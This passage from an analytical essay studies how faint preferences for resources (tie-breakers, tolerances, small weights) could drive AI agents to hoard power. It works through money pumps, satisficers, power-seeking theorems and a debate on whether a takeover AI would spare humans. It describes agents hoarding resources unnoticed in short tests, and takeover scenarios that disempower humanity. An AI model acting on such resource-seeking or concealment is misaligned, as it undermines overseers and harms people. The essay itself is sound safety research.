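The agent can avoid the circle by comparing every plan with the best one available, as the near-tie rule does when there are more than two plans. Manzini and Mariotti (2009), in *Choice by lexicographic semiorders*, study this procedure and point out that it can select a single option even where pairwise choices run in a circle. When X, Y and Z are all available, the best G is 10 and the cut-off is 9, which excludes Z. The agent then picks Y for its resources.

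If we remove X, the best G falls to 9.2 and the cut-off to 8.2, so Z stays in and the agent picks it. The agent's choice between Y and Z therefore depends on whether X is available, even though it wouldn't choose X. An agent with a fixed score for each plan can't behave like this, because if Y scores higher than Z, it does so on every menu.

For developers, this means that blocking one plan can make an agent seek more power. Suppose they withdraw a tool that X needs, which rules X out. The agent then switches from Y to Z, which does worse on the task but gives the agent twice the resources, although neither Y nor Z has changed. Tests that offer plans in pairs could also mislead developers, since the agent picks Z over Y in a pair but picks Y from the full set.

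### Draining the main goal by small swaps

Comparing whole menus doesn't help if the options arrive one at a time. Suppose the agent holds X, and a trader offers a series of swaps, charging 0.1 of G for each. The agent swaps X for Y, which leaves it with a G of 9.1, and then Y for Z, which leaves it with 8.2. The trader then offers X back with a G of 9.7, and the agent accepts because that is 1.5 higher. It now has the same resources as at the start and 0.3 less G, and the trader can repeat the cycle, which economists call a *money pump*.

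The trader can also do this without a circle. Each offer could lower G by 0.8 points, with the first adding one unit to R and each later one adding half as much as the one before. The agent accepts every offer because each loss is within its tolerance and each swap increases R. After 50 swaps it has lost 40 points of G and gained less than two units of R, and the loss can grow without limit if G has no floor. An agent with a fixed weight ε could lose at most 2ε in G from the same offers, and an exact tie-breaker would reject the first one.

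Tversky describes a car buyer who behaves much like this. The buyer plans to pay $2,089 for the simplest model, then accepts power steering, a radio, power brakes and other extras because each seems cheap next to the price of the car. The bill reaches $2,593. The buyer may then prefer the simplest car, having never been willing to pay $504 for the extras together.

An agent can protect itself by measuring every offer against the original best plan instead of its current one. With a fixed cut-off of 9, it would accept Y at 9.1 and refuse Z. But it then has to remember that original plan, so two agents in the same position with different histories may choose differently.

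### Why a tolerance breaks step-by-step planning

Planning methods for many-step problems usually rely on the *Bellman equation*, which defines the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. This works because the agent will take the best action when it gets there. An agent that applies a tolerance at every step may not, like the one that kept collecting processor-hours instead of working.

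Tercan and Prabhu illustrate the problem with a small maze. The agent's main goal is to reach the exit, where it gets its only main-goal reward, and its secondary goal is to avoid penalty squares on the way. A sensible agent would take a two-step detour around the penalty squares and then walk to the exit. Suppose the reward is 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The detour lowers the value of the agent's move from 0.9 to 0.729, so the tolerance must be at least 0.171 to allow it. Next to the exit, wasting a step by walking into a wall lowers the value by only 0.1, from 1 to 0.9. The same tolerance therefore allows the agent to waste that step and every later one, so it may never leave. Tercan and Prabhu calculate that no single tolerance allows the detour and forbids the wasted step unless γ is below about 0.62, and designers usually set γ close to 1.

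When the agent learned values from what it actually did instead of from an ideal future, its policy kept oscillating. A method that adjusts the whole policy did better. On a maze task of this type, four of ten training runs produced policies that succeeded in 90 percent of episodes.

### Would a capable agent drop the near-tie rule?

An agent that notices it keeps losing G through small swaps might well change how it chooses, because it is failing at its own main goal. Tversky cites evidence that people also tend to revise their circular choices when they see them.

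Two theoretical results indicate where such revisions might lead. In *Consequentialism, Non-Archimedean Probabilities, and Lexicographic Expected Utility*, Hammond uses axioms about consistent behaviour in decision trees to derive a preference ordering that satisfies independence. He treats continuity as a further assumption. By Hausner's theorem, such an ordering can be represented by either a single utility or a list of utilities compared in order of priority. If the agent cares only about average G and R, and wants more of both, the only options are the weighted trade-off and exact tie-breaking (or its reverse, with resources first).

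Tversky's theorem covers agents that compare options one criterion at a time, apply some continuous, increasing function to each difference, and add the results. With three or more criteria, their choices are transitive only if every function is a straight line, which makes the rule a weighted sum. With two criteria, the functions must have the same shape up to a change of units, and the choices match a weighted sum, possibly after rescaling G and R. The near-tie rule has a sudden step at the tolerance for G and no matching step for R, so it can't meet this condition.

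One objection is that the problem may rarely arise, since a money pump needs someone, or some unlucky environment, to offer the right swaps in the right order. Tversky doubted that his subjects were irrational. He argued that people use such rules as approximations that save effort, on the assumption that the world isn't designed to take advantage of them, though his experiments were designed to do so. His subjects also didn't notice that their preferences were circular, and some flatly denied it. An agent that never sees its discarded options again may not notice either.

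A tolerance can also be sensible if an agent can estimate its chance of success only to within 0.002, because treating smaller differences as ties saves effort and loses little. Such an agent might move towards exact tie-breaking as its estimates improve, since the tolerance was never part of what it wanted. It would then find fewer ties, so R would affect fewer of its choices. An agent that is truly indifferent to losses below 0.002 would have no reason to change as its estimates improve.

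An agent can stop the drain without giving up its tolerance. It can choose a whole policy at the start and stick to it, or keep track of how much of the tolerance it has used. Either way, its total loss of G, measured against the best plan at the start, stays within δ. Its choices still depend on the menu, but that alone doesn't let a trader drain it.

The pressure towards consistency is therefore limited. It counts strongly against a tolerance that resets at every step, but much less against one that covers a whole plan. It also gives an agent with an exact tie-breaker no reason to switch to a small weight, or the reverse, since neither produces circular preferences. A capable agent that has stopped losing G to repeated swaps could still have any of the three structures.

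## How often does a capable agent face a tie in its main goal?

Under exact tie-breaking, R affects a choice only when two or more plans share the highest available G. Without such ties, the agent would behave as if it had no preference for resources. Exact ties are rare when an agent is uncertain how its plans will turn out, but some goals and some ways of choosing produce many of them. Near-ties become more common as an agent considers more plans.

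### Why uncertainty removes exact ties

Suppose the research agent has finished its experiment and still holds 100 processor-hours. If it is certain that nothing can change the result, keeping the hours and releasing them have the same G, and an exact tie-breaker keeps them. Now suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that the agent will have to repeat the experiment and can succeed only with the spare hours. Keeping them raises G by 0.000001, so the two plans no longer tie. The agent still keeps the hours, but now for an instrumental reason, and it would do the same without R.

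A tiny chance can also count against holding resources. Suppose keeping the idle hours has one chance in 100,000 of triggering an audit, and an audit would void the result half the time. That lowers G by 0.000005, five times what the hours add to G by being available for a possible repeat. An agent that uses R only to break exact ties now releases them. An agent with a weight of 0.000005 per processor-hour keeps them, because R adds 0.0005 to its total and G falls by only 0.000004. An agent with a tolerance of 0.002 also keeps them, because the loss in G is smaller than that. So uncertainty can stop R from affecting the choice under exact tie-breaking while hardly changing how the other two structures behave.

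Several commenters on *VNM expected utility theory* argued that strictly secondary preferences might as well not exist. One pointed out that an agent can usually measure its first goal more closely instead of turning to its second. Another, Liron, argued that an agent given a wrapped box containing what it wants second most wouldn't bother to open it. The agent would do better to flap its arms, in case the butterfly effect raised the chance of what it wants most by one in a googol (1 followed by 100 zeros).

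Liron's example also requires the agent to have some reason to expect flapping to help more than it harms. If it has no idea, the possible help and harm cancel, so flapping has no advantage in expected G and the agent may as well open the box. A more capable agent can predict more of the small effects of its actions, so fewer of them cancel, and it should meet fewer exact ties than a weaker agent with the same goal.

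Near-ties can go the other way. In a simple model, the agent considers N plans whose G values fall independently and evenly between 0 and 1. The probability of an exact tie is zero for any N. The chance that at least one other plan comes within δ of the best is

1 − (1 − δ)ᴺ

With a tolerance of 0.002, the chance of a near-tie is about 2 percent for 10 plans, 18 percent for 100 and 86 percent for 1,000. An agent that uses the near-tie rule therefore lets R settle more of its choices as it searches more widely. Real plans aren't spread this evenly. Near-ties will be more common if many plans score just below the maximum, and rarer if one plan is far better than the rest.

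### Would the agent drop a preference it hardly ever uses?

Some forum writers go further and argue that a capable agent would remove its tie-breaker. Comparing plans on R takes some effort, and an agent that ranks G strictly first won't give up any G for R, so it should want to rewrite itself to consider only G.

The logic is sound for an exact tie-breaker but not for a small weight. Suppose comparing plans on R reduces G by 0.000001 per decision. An exact tie-breaker has a reason to delete R however small the reduction is. An agent with a weight of 0.000005 has a reason to keep R as long as it brings in more than 0.2 processor-hours per decision on average.

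But removing the tie-breaker may save almost no effort, because an agent can wait to check R until it finds that G ranks the plans equally. The removal would also take effort and could go wrong. Defenders of strict priority add that a secondary value never makes the agent do worse at its main goal, and gets it something else it wants whenever a tie occurs. And most AI agents today can't simply edit a preference out of their own networks.

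An exact tie-breaker could therefore stay in an agent for a long time without affecting its behavior, and developers who tested the agent only on unfinished, uncertain tasks would be unlikely to notice it.

### What produces ties

Two options tie when they differ only in features that don't affect the main goal, G. If G depends only on whether an experiment succeeds, the agent is indifferent to the name of its output folder and to which of two identical machines it uses. It may also be indifferent to more important things, such as whose processors it has taken. A narrow goal leaves out more of these than a broad one. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) writes that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. If G includes values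 like these, stealing processors and leaving them alone are not tied.

*Capped goals.* The *VNM expected utility theory* discussion gives the example of an AI that wants above all to make a light bright, and secondarily to make it red. Once the light is as bright as it can get, the AI chooses by colour. But the AI has to know that the light has reached its maximum brightness, and like Bostrom's paperclip agent, it can keep checking. *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (Soares, 2017) describes an enchanted broom that is 99.9 percent sure it has filled a cauldron. The broom can use spare resources to become a little surer, so its expected score keeps rising even though its goal is capped.

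A cap can also apply to the expected score instead of to each outcome. An agent that wants an expected nine paperclips, and no more, values a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips as highly as nine certain ones, because the gamble averages ten paperclips. If the cap applies to the number of paperclips before averaging, the gamble is worth almost nothing. Capping the average produces many ties even under uncertainty, while capping each outcome produces them only when the agent can do nothing more to improve its chances.

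*Finished tasks.* If G is a score recorded at noon, nothing the agent does afterwards can change it. All its plans for the afternoon then tie on G, so R can decide among them. A small chance that the score will be reopened removes these ties. But an agent that has only seen final scores may treat this one as final too, and then its main goal gives it no reason to return resources.

Limited numerical precision can create ties between scores that differ slightly. One common number format for neural networks keeps only eight significant binary digits, so its values between 0.5 and 1 are about 0.004 apart. In this format, the research agent's scores of 0.900 and 0.899 both round to about 0.898, while 0.890 rounds to about 0.891. An exact tie-breaker using these rounded scores would pick plan C, with its 100 processor-hours, over plan B, with its five.

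Estimating G precisely can also take too long. An agent would need about 720,000 trial runs of each plan to tell a success rate of 0.900 from one of 0.899 by simulation, with the gap at twice its standard error. A commenter on the same forum post compared this to a cup of coffee cooling towards room temperature. In theory the coffee never quite reaches it, but in practice the remaining difference becomes smaller than the thermometer's noise. The post's author accepted the comparison, provided that the agent can't remove the noise by thinking harder, and gave the example of someone who has to bid in one of two auctions that are about to close.

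Noise alone does not create a tie. If an agent estimates 0.9003 for one plan and 0.8998 for another, it can pick the first, even if the difference is due to chance, and R then has no influence. R matters only if the agent treats estimates as equal when it can't reliably tell them apart, which amounts to using the near-tie rule.

### When the agent can't compare two plans

So far, the agent has assigned one probability to each outcome. It might instead consider several sets of assumptions reasonable and rank one plan above another only if that plan does better under all of them. Suppose two such sets give the following chances of success.

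| Plan | First assumptions | Second assumptions | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.60 | 0.60 | 10 |
| Y | 0.64 | 0.58 | 5 |
| Z | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0 |

Neither X nor Y is better under both. Raising X's chances by 0.001 would break a tie but leaves this comparison undecided, so the two plans aren't tied. Some defenders of strict priority argue that a lower-ranked value should settle such cases too. They reason that the main goal gives the agent no reason to choose one plan over the other, and the agent still cares about its secondary value, so it may as well use that value to decide.

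If an agent works like this, R could settle many of its choices, because complicated plans often do better under some assumptions and worse under others, and more thinking may not change that. But the agent's choices can then form a circle, as they can under the near-tie rule. For example, it picks X over Y because X gives it more resources, and Y over Z for the same reason, but it picks Z over X because Z is more likely to succeed under both sets of assumptions.

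An agent can avoid this by averaging over its sets of assumptions. If it weights each set equally, the chances of success are 0.60, 0.61 and 0.615, so it chooses Z and R plays no part. The argument that uncertainty removes ties therefore depends on the agent reducing its uncertainty to a single number for each plan. Whether trained agents do that is an open question, and an agent could do it in only some situations.

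### Satisficers

Ties are also common for a *satisficer*, an agent that accepts any plan whose expected score reaches a set threshold. In the four-plan example, a maximiser of G finds a tie only between A and B. A satisficer with a threshold of 0.85 accepts all four plans, and if R breaks the tie, it picks D for its 10,000 processor-hours. With a threshold of 0.895, it picks C.

A satisficer's threshold is fixed, unlike the near-tie rule's cut-off. If the best available G rises from 0.90 to 0.99 and the threshold stays at 0.85, the agent might give up as much as 0.14 of G for resources, up from 0.05. So an agent that seems to have modest aims for its task may pursue resources much more ambitiously.

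Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argues that a satisficer may not stay one. A maximiser always makes the choice with the highest expected score and a satisficer sometimes doesn't, so a maximiser's expected score is at least as high as the satisficer would get. If a satisficer can modify itself, becoming a maximiser may be the easiest way to reach its threshold. Armstrong makes an exception for cases where others would penalise the agent for being a maximiser.

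A commenter gave the example of a game show. Sally is a satisficer who needs an expected nine paperclips. A coin toss gives her eight if she loses. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and she gets ten if she turns those down. She would accept the nine, so before the toss she expects only 8.5. A maximiser would wait for the ten and so expect exactly nine, which gives Sally a reason to make herself a maximiser before the toss.

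Other commenters replied that Sally needn't change herself if she can choose a whole strategy in advance and stick to it, because she can decide to turn down the first offer. Such an agent still faces a tie whenever several strategies reach the threshold, so R can break it. Armstrong accepts that a satisficer that already expects to reach its threshold has no need to become a maximiser. If R is its tie-breaker, it will become one only if that brings more resources than its other acceptable options.

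Turner, who argued that agents may come to want power intrinsically, has also studied satisficers without that preference, which pick at random from the outcomes that reach their threshold. Suppose three outcomes score 9, 6 and 1 in some order, and two of them require extra resources. With a threshold of 5, two outcomes are always acceptable. Averaged over the six possible orders, the satisficer ends up with a resource-requiring outcome two times in three, because there are more of them. With R as a tie-breaker, it always ends up with one, since any two of the three outcomes include at least one that requires resources. A maximiser has no ties here, so R changes nothing and its rate stays at two in three.

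Turner's general results cover many decision rules that depend only on expected scores. They count how often an agent seeks power across the different ways of assigning the same scores to outcomes. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) objects to a related theorem by Turner and colleagues, arguing that designers don't choose goals at random. This is a good reason not to treat two in three as a forecast, but it doesn't affect the point about R, because a satisficer with this tie-breaker picks an outcome that requires resources whichever of the six orders its designers chose.

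### Free resources in an ignored region

Ties can also occur when a goal covers only part of the world. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, model a universe with several regions. The agent can act in each region, spend resources there and collect new ones. It assigns a value to each region's final state, and its score is the sum of these values. The agent is *indifferent* to a region if it values all of that region's states equally, but it can still use that region's resources in other regions. The agent knows what every action will do, so there is no uncertainty to break its ties.

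In this model, a *cheap lunch* is a series of actions in one region that never uses up resources and at some point yields new ones. It may need some resources to get started. The paper's example is building solar panels, which eventually generate as much energy as it took to build them.

Theorem 1 covers a cheap lunch in a region the agent is indifferent to. If some optimal strategy leaves enough resources unused to carry out the cheap lunch, at least one optimal strategy collects new resources from that region. Adding the cheap lunch to the original strategy changes nothing in the other regions, the agent doesn't care what changes in this one, and having more resources never removes an option. The strategies with and without the cheap lunch therefore get the same score.

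Suppose a cheap lunch provides what the agent needs to score higher in the other regions than it could without anything from the indifferent one. Then, by Theorem 2, every optimal strategy collects new resources from the indifferent region. Theorem 3 extends this to an agent that cares a little about the region, provided the improvement elsewhere exceeds the difference in value between the region's best and worst states.

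As Thorstad points out, Theorem 1 shows only that the agent doesn't mind taking the resources, so it might equally well leave them. But if the agent also has R as a tie-breaker, and would end up with more resources by taking them, then leaving them is no longer one of its best plans. Even this very faint preference is enough to make the agent always take them.

#### The Bit Universe

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the theorems with a toy world called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X means burned. Burning a 0 or a 1 yields one unit of energy and permanently turns the bit into an X. Flipping a 0 to a 1, or back, uses one unit. The agent gives each region a weight and tries to end up with the highest weighted number of 1s.

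For example, suppose one region has weight 0 and eight unburned bits, another has weight 1 with five 1s and three 0s, and the agent starts without energy. The agent burns three bits in the weight-0 region and uses the energy to flip the three 0s, raising its score from 5 to the maximum of 8. Theorem 2 applies because without the weight-0 region the agent could score at most 6, by burning one of the three 0s and using the energy to flip another.

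Burning the other five bits doesn't change the score, so whether to burn them is a tie. Of the 256 possible sets of bits to burn in the ignored region, the 219 with at least three bits all allow the maximum score. A single-minded agent might choose any of them. If R is the energy left at the end, an agent that uses R as an exact tie-breaker and an agent that gives R a small weight both burn all eight bits and keep five units. We therefore can't tell from this region which structure an agent has.

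The ties disappear when the other regions contain enough 0s. Benson-Tilsen and Soares show that if those regions contain at least as many 0s as the ignored region has bits, every optimal strategy burns all of the ignored region's bits or all but one. An agent with no preference for resources would then burn almost as many of those bits as an agent that wanted resources for their own sake.

#### A region that matters slightly

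The tie-breaker and the small weight lead to different behavior in a variation that Benson-Tilsen and Soares don't consider. In this variation, all eight bits in the formerly ignored region are 1s, and each is worth 0.001 to the main goal. The other region stays the same, and the weighted agent values each unit of leftover energy at 0.01.

| Structure | Bits burned | G | Energy left |
|---|---|---|---|
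| Exact tie-breaking | 3 | 8.005 | 0 |
| Near-tie rule, tolerance 0.002 | 5 | 8.003 | 2 |
| Weighted trade-off, weight 0.01 | 8 | 8.000 | 5 |

All three agents burn the first three bits, because each burn lowers G by only 0.001 and allows a flip that raises it by 1. Further burns would only lower G, so the exact tie-breaker preserves the remaining five bits. The near-tie agent burns two more and stops at its tolerance. The weighted agent gains 0.01 and loses 0.001 with each further burn, so it burns the whole region.

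Uncertainty matters less when a region is worth 0.001 per bit than when the main goal ignores it. Suppose a bit in the other region might later turn back into a 0, and one stored unit of energy would repair it. Any chance of this gives an exact tie-breaker a main-goal reason to burn a fourth bit in a region worth nothing. In a region worth 0.001 per bit, it burns the fourth bit only if the chance exceeds one in a thousand.

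Thorstad objects that Benson-Tilsen and Soares simply assume the weights, and that designers could give a large weight to the region where humans live. How large it has to be depends on how the agent's preference for resources is structured. When the main goal has no further use for energy, any positive weight per bit protects the remaining 1s from an exact tie-breaker, but protecting them from this weighted agent takes more than 0.01 per bit. Meeting these minimums is not enough if the main goal can use the energy for something worth more. If the other region started with eight 0s, all three agents would burn every bit of the region worth 0.001 per bit. Designers can also only give weight to things they have thought of, and anything they leave out has a weight of zero.

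## How large can the resulting power-seeking become?

Even an agent with no preference for resources in themselves wants them if they help achieve its main goal. Adding a faint preference can leave this baseline demand almost unchanged or raise it far higher, depending mainly on how quickly additional resources stop helping with the main goal.

### How much power does the main goal already make useful?

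The best-known result about the baseline comes from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They work with Markov decision processes and define the power of a state as the average, over many possible goals, of the best score an agent could get from there:

power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of (V(s) − r(s))

V(s) is the highest discounted total reward available from state s under a given goal, and r(s) is the reward for being in s now. Subtracting r(s) leaves only the reward that the agent can still influence, and the fraction in front converts this total into a value per step.

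If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent that has shut down has a power of 1/2, because it stays in one state forever and the average reward there is 1/2. An agent that can either stay where it is or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, because it can choose the state with the higher reward, and the larger of two such random numbers averages 2/3.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives a toy example in which an agent can shut down or enter one of two rooms. Between them, the rooms contain three states where it can stay forever. If shutting down gives the best long-run average reward under some goal, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of those three states produces a new goal for which it is best to keep running. Each goal that favours shutdown can be paired in this way with one that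 doesn't, so shutdown is best for at most half of the ways to assign the same rewards to states. Turner and Tadepalli lower this to a quarter, which makes sense because there are three such swaps. They add that perhaps only one goal in a million would make it best for Pac-Man to die immediately.

These results count goals and don't measure how many resources an agent would take. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents with a long time horizon tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. They also describe an environment where seeking power is a detour for most goals.

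#### Why the baseline is hard to predict

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney gives a more general definition, in which an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries over outcomes. Sometimes one position offers every lottery that another does, plus a bit more in every direction. Any agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes then prefers the first position and will accept some small risk to reach it. Extra money or computing power can give an agent roughly this kind of advantage.

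Usually, though, each position offers something the other lacks. For example, an agent might face four possible outcomes from either of two positions. In the first position, it can rule out any single outcome, and the other three become equally likely. In the second, it can raise the chance of any single outcome to 1/2, which leaves 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that finds three outcomes perfect and one worthless scores 1 in the first position and 5/6 in the second. If it finds one outcome perfect and the rest worthless, it scores 1/3 in the first and 1/2 in the second. The better position depends on the agent's goal, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can avoid this problem.

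He makes an exception for agents that have a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power. Almost any goal makes such power attractive, unless the agent already expects to do very well without it or the downsides of trying are too great. He thinks the theory may predict little about what agents do in a world where many of them compete.

Even if most agents want some power, it doesn't follow that many want enough to disempower humanity. Thorstad argues that this stronger claim needs its own defence and that the power-seeking theorems don't provide one.

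He also shows how much the counting depends on the way a model divides up outcomes. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like count sheep. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour Dreamland, so designers could make agents harmless by telling them about it. A clever agent would presumably notice that these states are all much alike, but then the number of states is also a poor guide to whether it would avoid shutdown.

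The objection doesn't carry over to R, because R depends on the resources the agent holds, and having a thousand ways to count sheep doesn't give the agent any more processors. How much R adds depends on how an agent would divide its resources.

### Dividing resources between the goal and a hoard

An agent has W units of resources. It spends x of them on its main goal and keeps the other h = W − x as a hoard. R is the size of the hoard, unless stated otherwise. The weight ε is one millionth and the tolerance δ is 0.001.

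If the goal is linear, with G = x, each hoarded unit lowers G by 1, so the weighted agent hoards nothing as long as ε is below 1, however large W is. A translation agent would behave this way if it could always find another page to translate and each page was as valuable as the last.

If the goal is capped, with G = x up to 10 units and G = 10 beyond that, an eleventh unit adds nothing to G. The agent with exact tie-breaking and the agent with a small weight on resources both hoard everything above 10 units. The near-tie agent hoards a thousandth of a unit more.

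*A saturating goal.* Suppose G = 1 − e^(−x), which could be the chance that an experiment succeeds. Each extra unit removes about 63 percent of the remaining chance of failure. The next bit of resources raises G at a rate of e^(−x), and the weighted agent stops spending on the goal when this rate falls to ε:

e^(−x) = ε, so x = ln(1/ε) ≈ 13.8

An agent that gives resources a small weight spends about 13.8 units on its goal and hoards the rest, which is 6.2 units out of 20, or 986.2 out of 1,000. An agent that uses resources only to break exact ties hoards nothing, because even the thousandth unit raises its goal score, G, slightly. If the agent instead treats options as tied whenever G is within 0.001 of the best available, it spends about 6.9 units on the goal and hoards the rest.

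*Logarithmic returns on both sides.* Now let G = ln x and R = ln h, so that doubling either amount always adds the same to its score. The weighted agent divides its resources so that 1/x = ε/h, which gives

h = ε/(1 + ε) × W

This is a fixed-share preference. The agent hoards about one millionth of whatever it has.

| Main goal | Hoard with exact tie-breaking | Hoard with a tolerance of 0.001 | Hoard with a weight of 0.000001 |
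|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | nothing | 0.001 units | nothing |
| Capped at 10 units | 50% of 20, 99% of 1,000 | 50% of 20, 99% of 1,000 | 50% of 20, 99% of 1,000 |
| Saturating | nothing | 65% of 20, 99.3% of 1,000 | 31% of 20, 98.6% of 1,000 |
| Logarithmic, with R = ln h | nothing | 0.1% of any amount | 0.0001% of any amount |

With a saturating goal, the same weight on resources can have no noticeable effect when an agent has few of them, but lead it to hoard almost everything when it has many. With ten units, the weighted agent spends them all on the experiment, as a single-minded agent would. Above 13.8 units, it hoards every additional unit, even though its preferences haven't changed.

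With 1,000 units, the hoard lowers the experiment's chance of success by about one millionth, far less than the general bound of 0.001 on the loss in G. A user who looked only at results would have no complaint, even though 98.6 percent of the resources had gone elsewhere.

#### Does it help if the preference is even fainter?

When the goal saturates, making the weight ε smaller hardly reduces hoarding. It only raises the amount of resources the agent needs before it starts to hoard. If ε is one billionth instead of one millionth, the agent spends 20.7 units on its goal instead of 13.8. At one trillionth it spends 27.6, so an agent with 1,000 units still hoards 97 percent of them.

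The delay is longer if the goal levels off more slowly. With G = x/(1 + x) and the weight of one millionth, the agent puts 999 units toward the goal and hoards the rest, which is one unit if it has 1,000 and 999,001 if it has a million. Goals that look equally modest can therefore lead to very different hoards at the same wealth.

A preference for resources can level off too, which limits how much G the agent will give up but doesn't necessarily keep the hoard small. If the main goal saturates as before and R = ln h, the agent still hoards about 979 out of 1,000 units, because the value of an extra unit falls much faster for G than for R. If the goal is linear and R = ln h, the hoard stays at one millionth of a unit however rich the agent becomes. If G = ln x and R = h, the agent spends the first million units on the goal and hoards the rest.

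The agent hoards a fixed share of its resources only if the two scores level off at the same rate, and that share need not equal the weight. If each score is the square root of the resources devoted to it, for example, an agent with a weight of one millionth hoards about one trillionth of its resources.

Exact tie-breaking looks safest in the table, but its safety depends on the agent being able to detect tiny differences in G. In a number format with eight significant binary digits, 1 − e^(−x) rounds to exactly 1 once x exceeds about 6.2. Beyond that point, spending more no longer seems to improve the experiment, so the agent hoards the rest. With the 53 significant binary digits that most scientific software uses, this point moves to about 37 units, but an agent with 1,000 units would still hoard 96 percent of them.

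### How much would the agent pay to get more?

So far the agent has only divided resources it already had. It may also be able to acquire more, but doing so would set back its main goal somewhat, because it takes time and people might notice and stop the agent. Suppose each extra unit lowers G by a small fixed amount c, and the main goal saturates as before.

A single-minded agent acquires resources until the next unit would raise its chance of success by less than c. If c is one hundred-millionth, it stops at 18.4 units, because e^(−18.4) is about one hundred-millionth. An agent with exact tie-breaking stops there too.

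Each further unit lowers the weighted agent's chance of success by one hundred-millionth but adds one millionth through R, so the agent has no reason to stop. At about 100 million units, its chance of success reaches zero, and hoarding more can't lower it further. The near-tie agent stops at 100,000 units, when it has used up its tolerance of 0.001.

If people make resources harder to acquire, so that c is one hundred-thousandth, the weighted agent stops at 11.5 units, as the single-minded one does, because R no longer outweighs c for a further unit. The near-tie agent still hoards 100 units. A modest c can therefore completely cancel the effect of a small weight, but only while c exceeds ε.

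The baseline, a single-minded agent with a saturating goal, always has some use for another unit of resources, just as Bostrom's paperclip agent can always use more to check its work again. But that use soon becomes so small that almost any drawback outweighs it. R gives the weighted agent a reason to continue that doesn't shrink.

### Why the time horizon matters

R might count resources at every step instead of only at the end. Training often gives rewards step by step, so an agent could come to like *having* spare processors at each step. Holding one unit for T steps then adds εT to the weighted total.

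Suppose the agent has ten units, completes its experiment at the start, and keeps the hoard for the rest of the run. G is 1 − e^(−x) and counts once. With a weight of one millionth per unit per step and no discounting, the result depends heavily on how long the run lasts.

| Steps | Total weight on each hoarded unit | Share hoarded | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001 | 0% | 0.99995 |
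| 100 | 0.0001 | 8% | 0.9999 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 54% | 0.99 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 100% | 0 |

If training episodes last 100 steps, the agent hoards few resources and the loss in success is almost impossible to measure. But the same agent abandons its experiment when it is deployed for a million steps.

Discounting limits this effect. With a discount factor of 0.99, all the steps of an endless run count for as much as 100 undiscounted ones, so the effect never exceeds the second row. With 0.9999, they count for as much as 10,000, which is the third row. The effect disappears if the main goal gives reward at every step. If an agent earns reward for each moment a website stays online, a longer run increases the reward at stake from both the main goal and resources, and the exchange rate between them stays the same.

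Under either tie-breaking rule, a longer run does not raise the limit on how much of its chance of success an agent will give up for resources. An exact tie-breaker gives up none, even to hold resources for a million steps. A near-tie agent gives up at most its tolerance, provided that the tolerance applies to the whole run rather than to each step. Both may still have more opportunities to hoard in a longer run, since they may spend much of it with their task finished.

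Power-seeking can become even larger when resources grow. If a hoard grows by 1 percent per step, one unit becomes about 21,000 after 1,000 steps. A weight of one millionth on the final amount then makes that first unit worth 0.021, enough for the agent to accept a noticeably lower chance of success in exchange for it.

The baseline also depends on the horizon. In the toy example from Turner and colleagues, with each state's reward drawn independently from the same distribution, an agent that cares only about the next step is equally likely to prefer either room, while one that cares about the long run is more likely to prefer the room with more places to stay. So a tendency to gather more in longer runs doesn't by itself show an intrinsic preference.

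### Would an AI that cared slightly about humans spare them?

AI safety researchers have argued over much the same calculation with the roles reversed. They imagine AI systems that have taken control of the world and want resources for their own goals, but also care very slightly about humans, and they disagree about whether that would be enough to keep people alive.

In 2023 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that even slight kindness might be enough for an AI to spare humans. He guessed that an AI would gain only between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing everyone, since keeping Earth livable would delay its expansion by perhaps a month. Humans spend much more than a millionth of their resources on protecting the preferences of weaker creatures, so he thought it would be strange to be confident that AI systems will be a million times less kind. He also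 saw almost no selection pressure against kindness that takes so few resources. He still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50 percent.

Nate Soares agreed that people would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future if an AI used a trillionth of its resources to give them what they want, in the right way. He doubted that a slight preference would lead to this, because an agent may put nothing toward a goal that needs few resources if it can use them for something similar that it likes better. He said he might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of all fish, but not if the same $5 could help them in a way that fitted better with his other values.

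Part of their disagreement is about what it means to care for someone, which arithmetic can't settle. The part about quantities is easier to see in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI. He was answering people who thought AI systems would leave Earth alone because the solar system has so many other resources. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would have to give up about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its energy to let sunlight through to Earth. Yudkowsky compares this with asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault, who had $170 billion, for $77, which Arnault could easily afford but wouldn't necessarily give.

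Yudkowsky argues that being rich makes a gift easy to give but doesn't create any wish to give it. This is right, and it doesn't conflict with Christiano's argument, because Christiano assumes that the AI cares a little. It is harder to say whether caring a little is enough.

#### A slight preference or a slight share?

The question came up again in 2025, in response to Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. Ryan Greenblatt, its author, estimates that keeping humans alive would take well under a billionth of the resources AI systems could eventually reach. He thinks there is about an 85 percent chance that they would have at least some small motivation to do so, and about a 20 percent chance that a small motivation wouldn't be enough. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* similarly holds that slight concern for human welfare could leave people alive with a small share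 of the resources and no control over the future.

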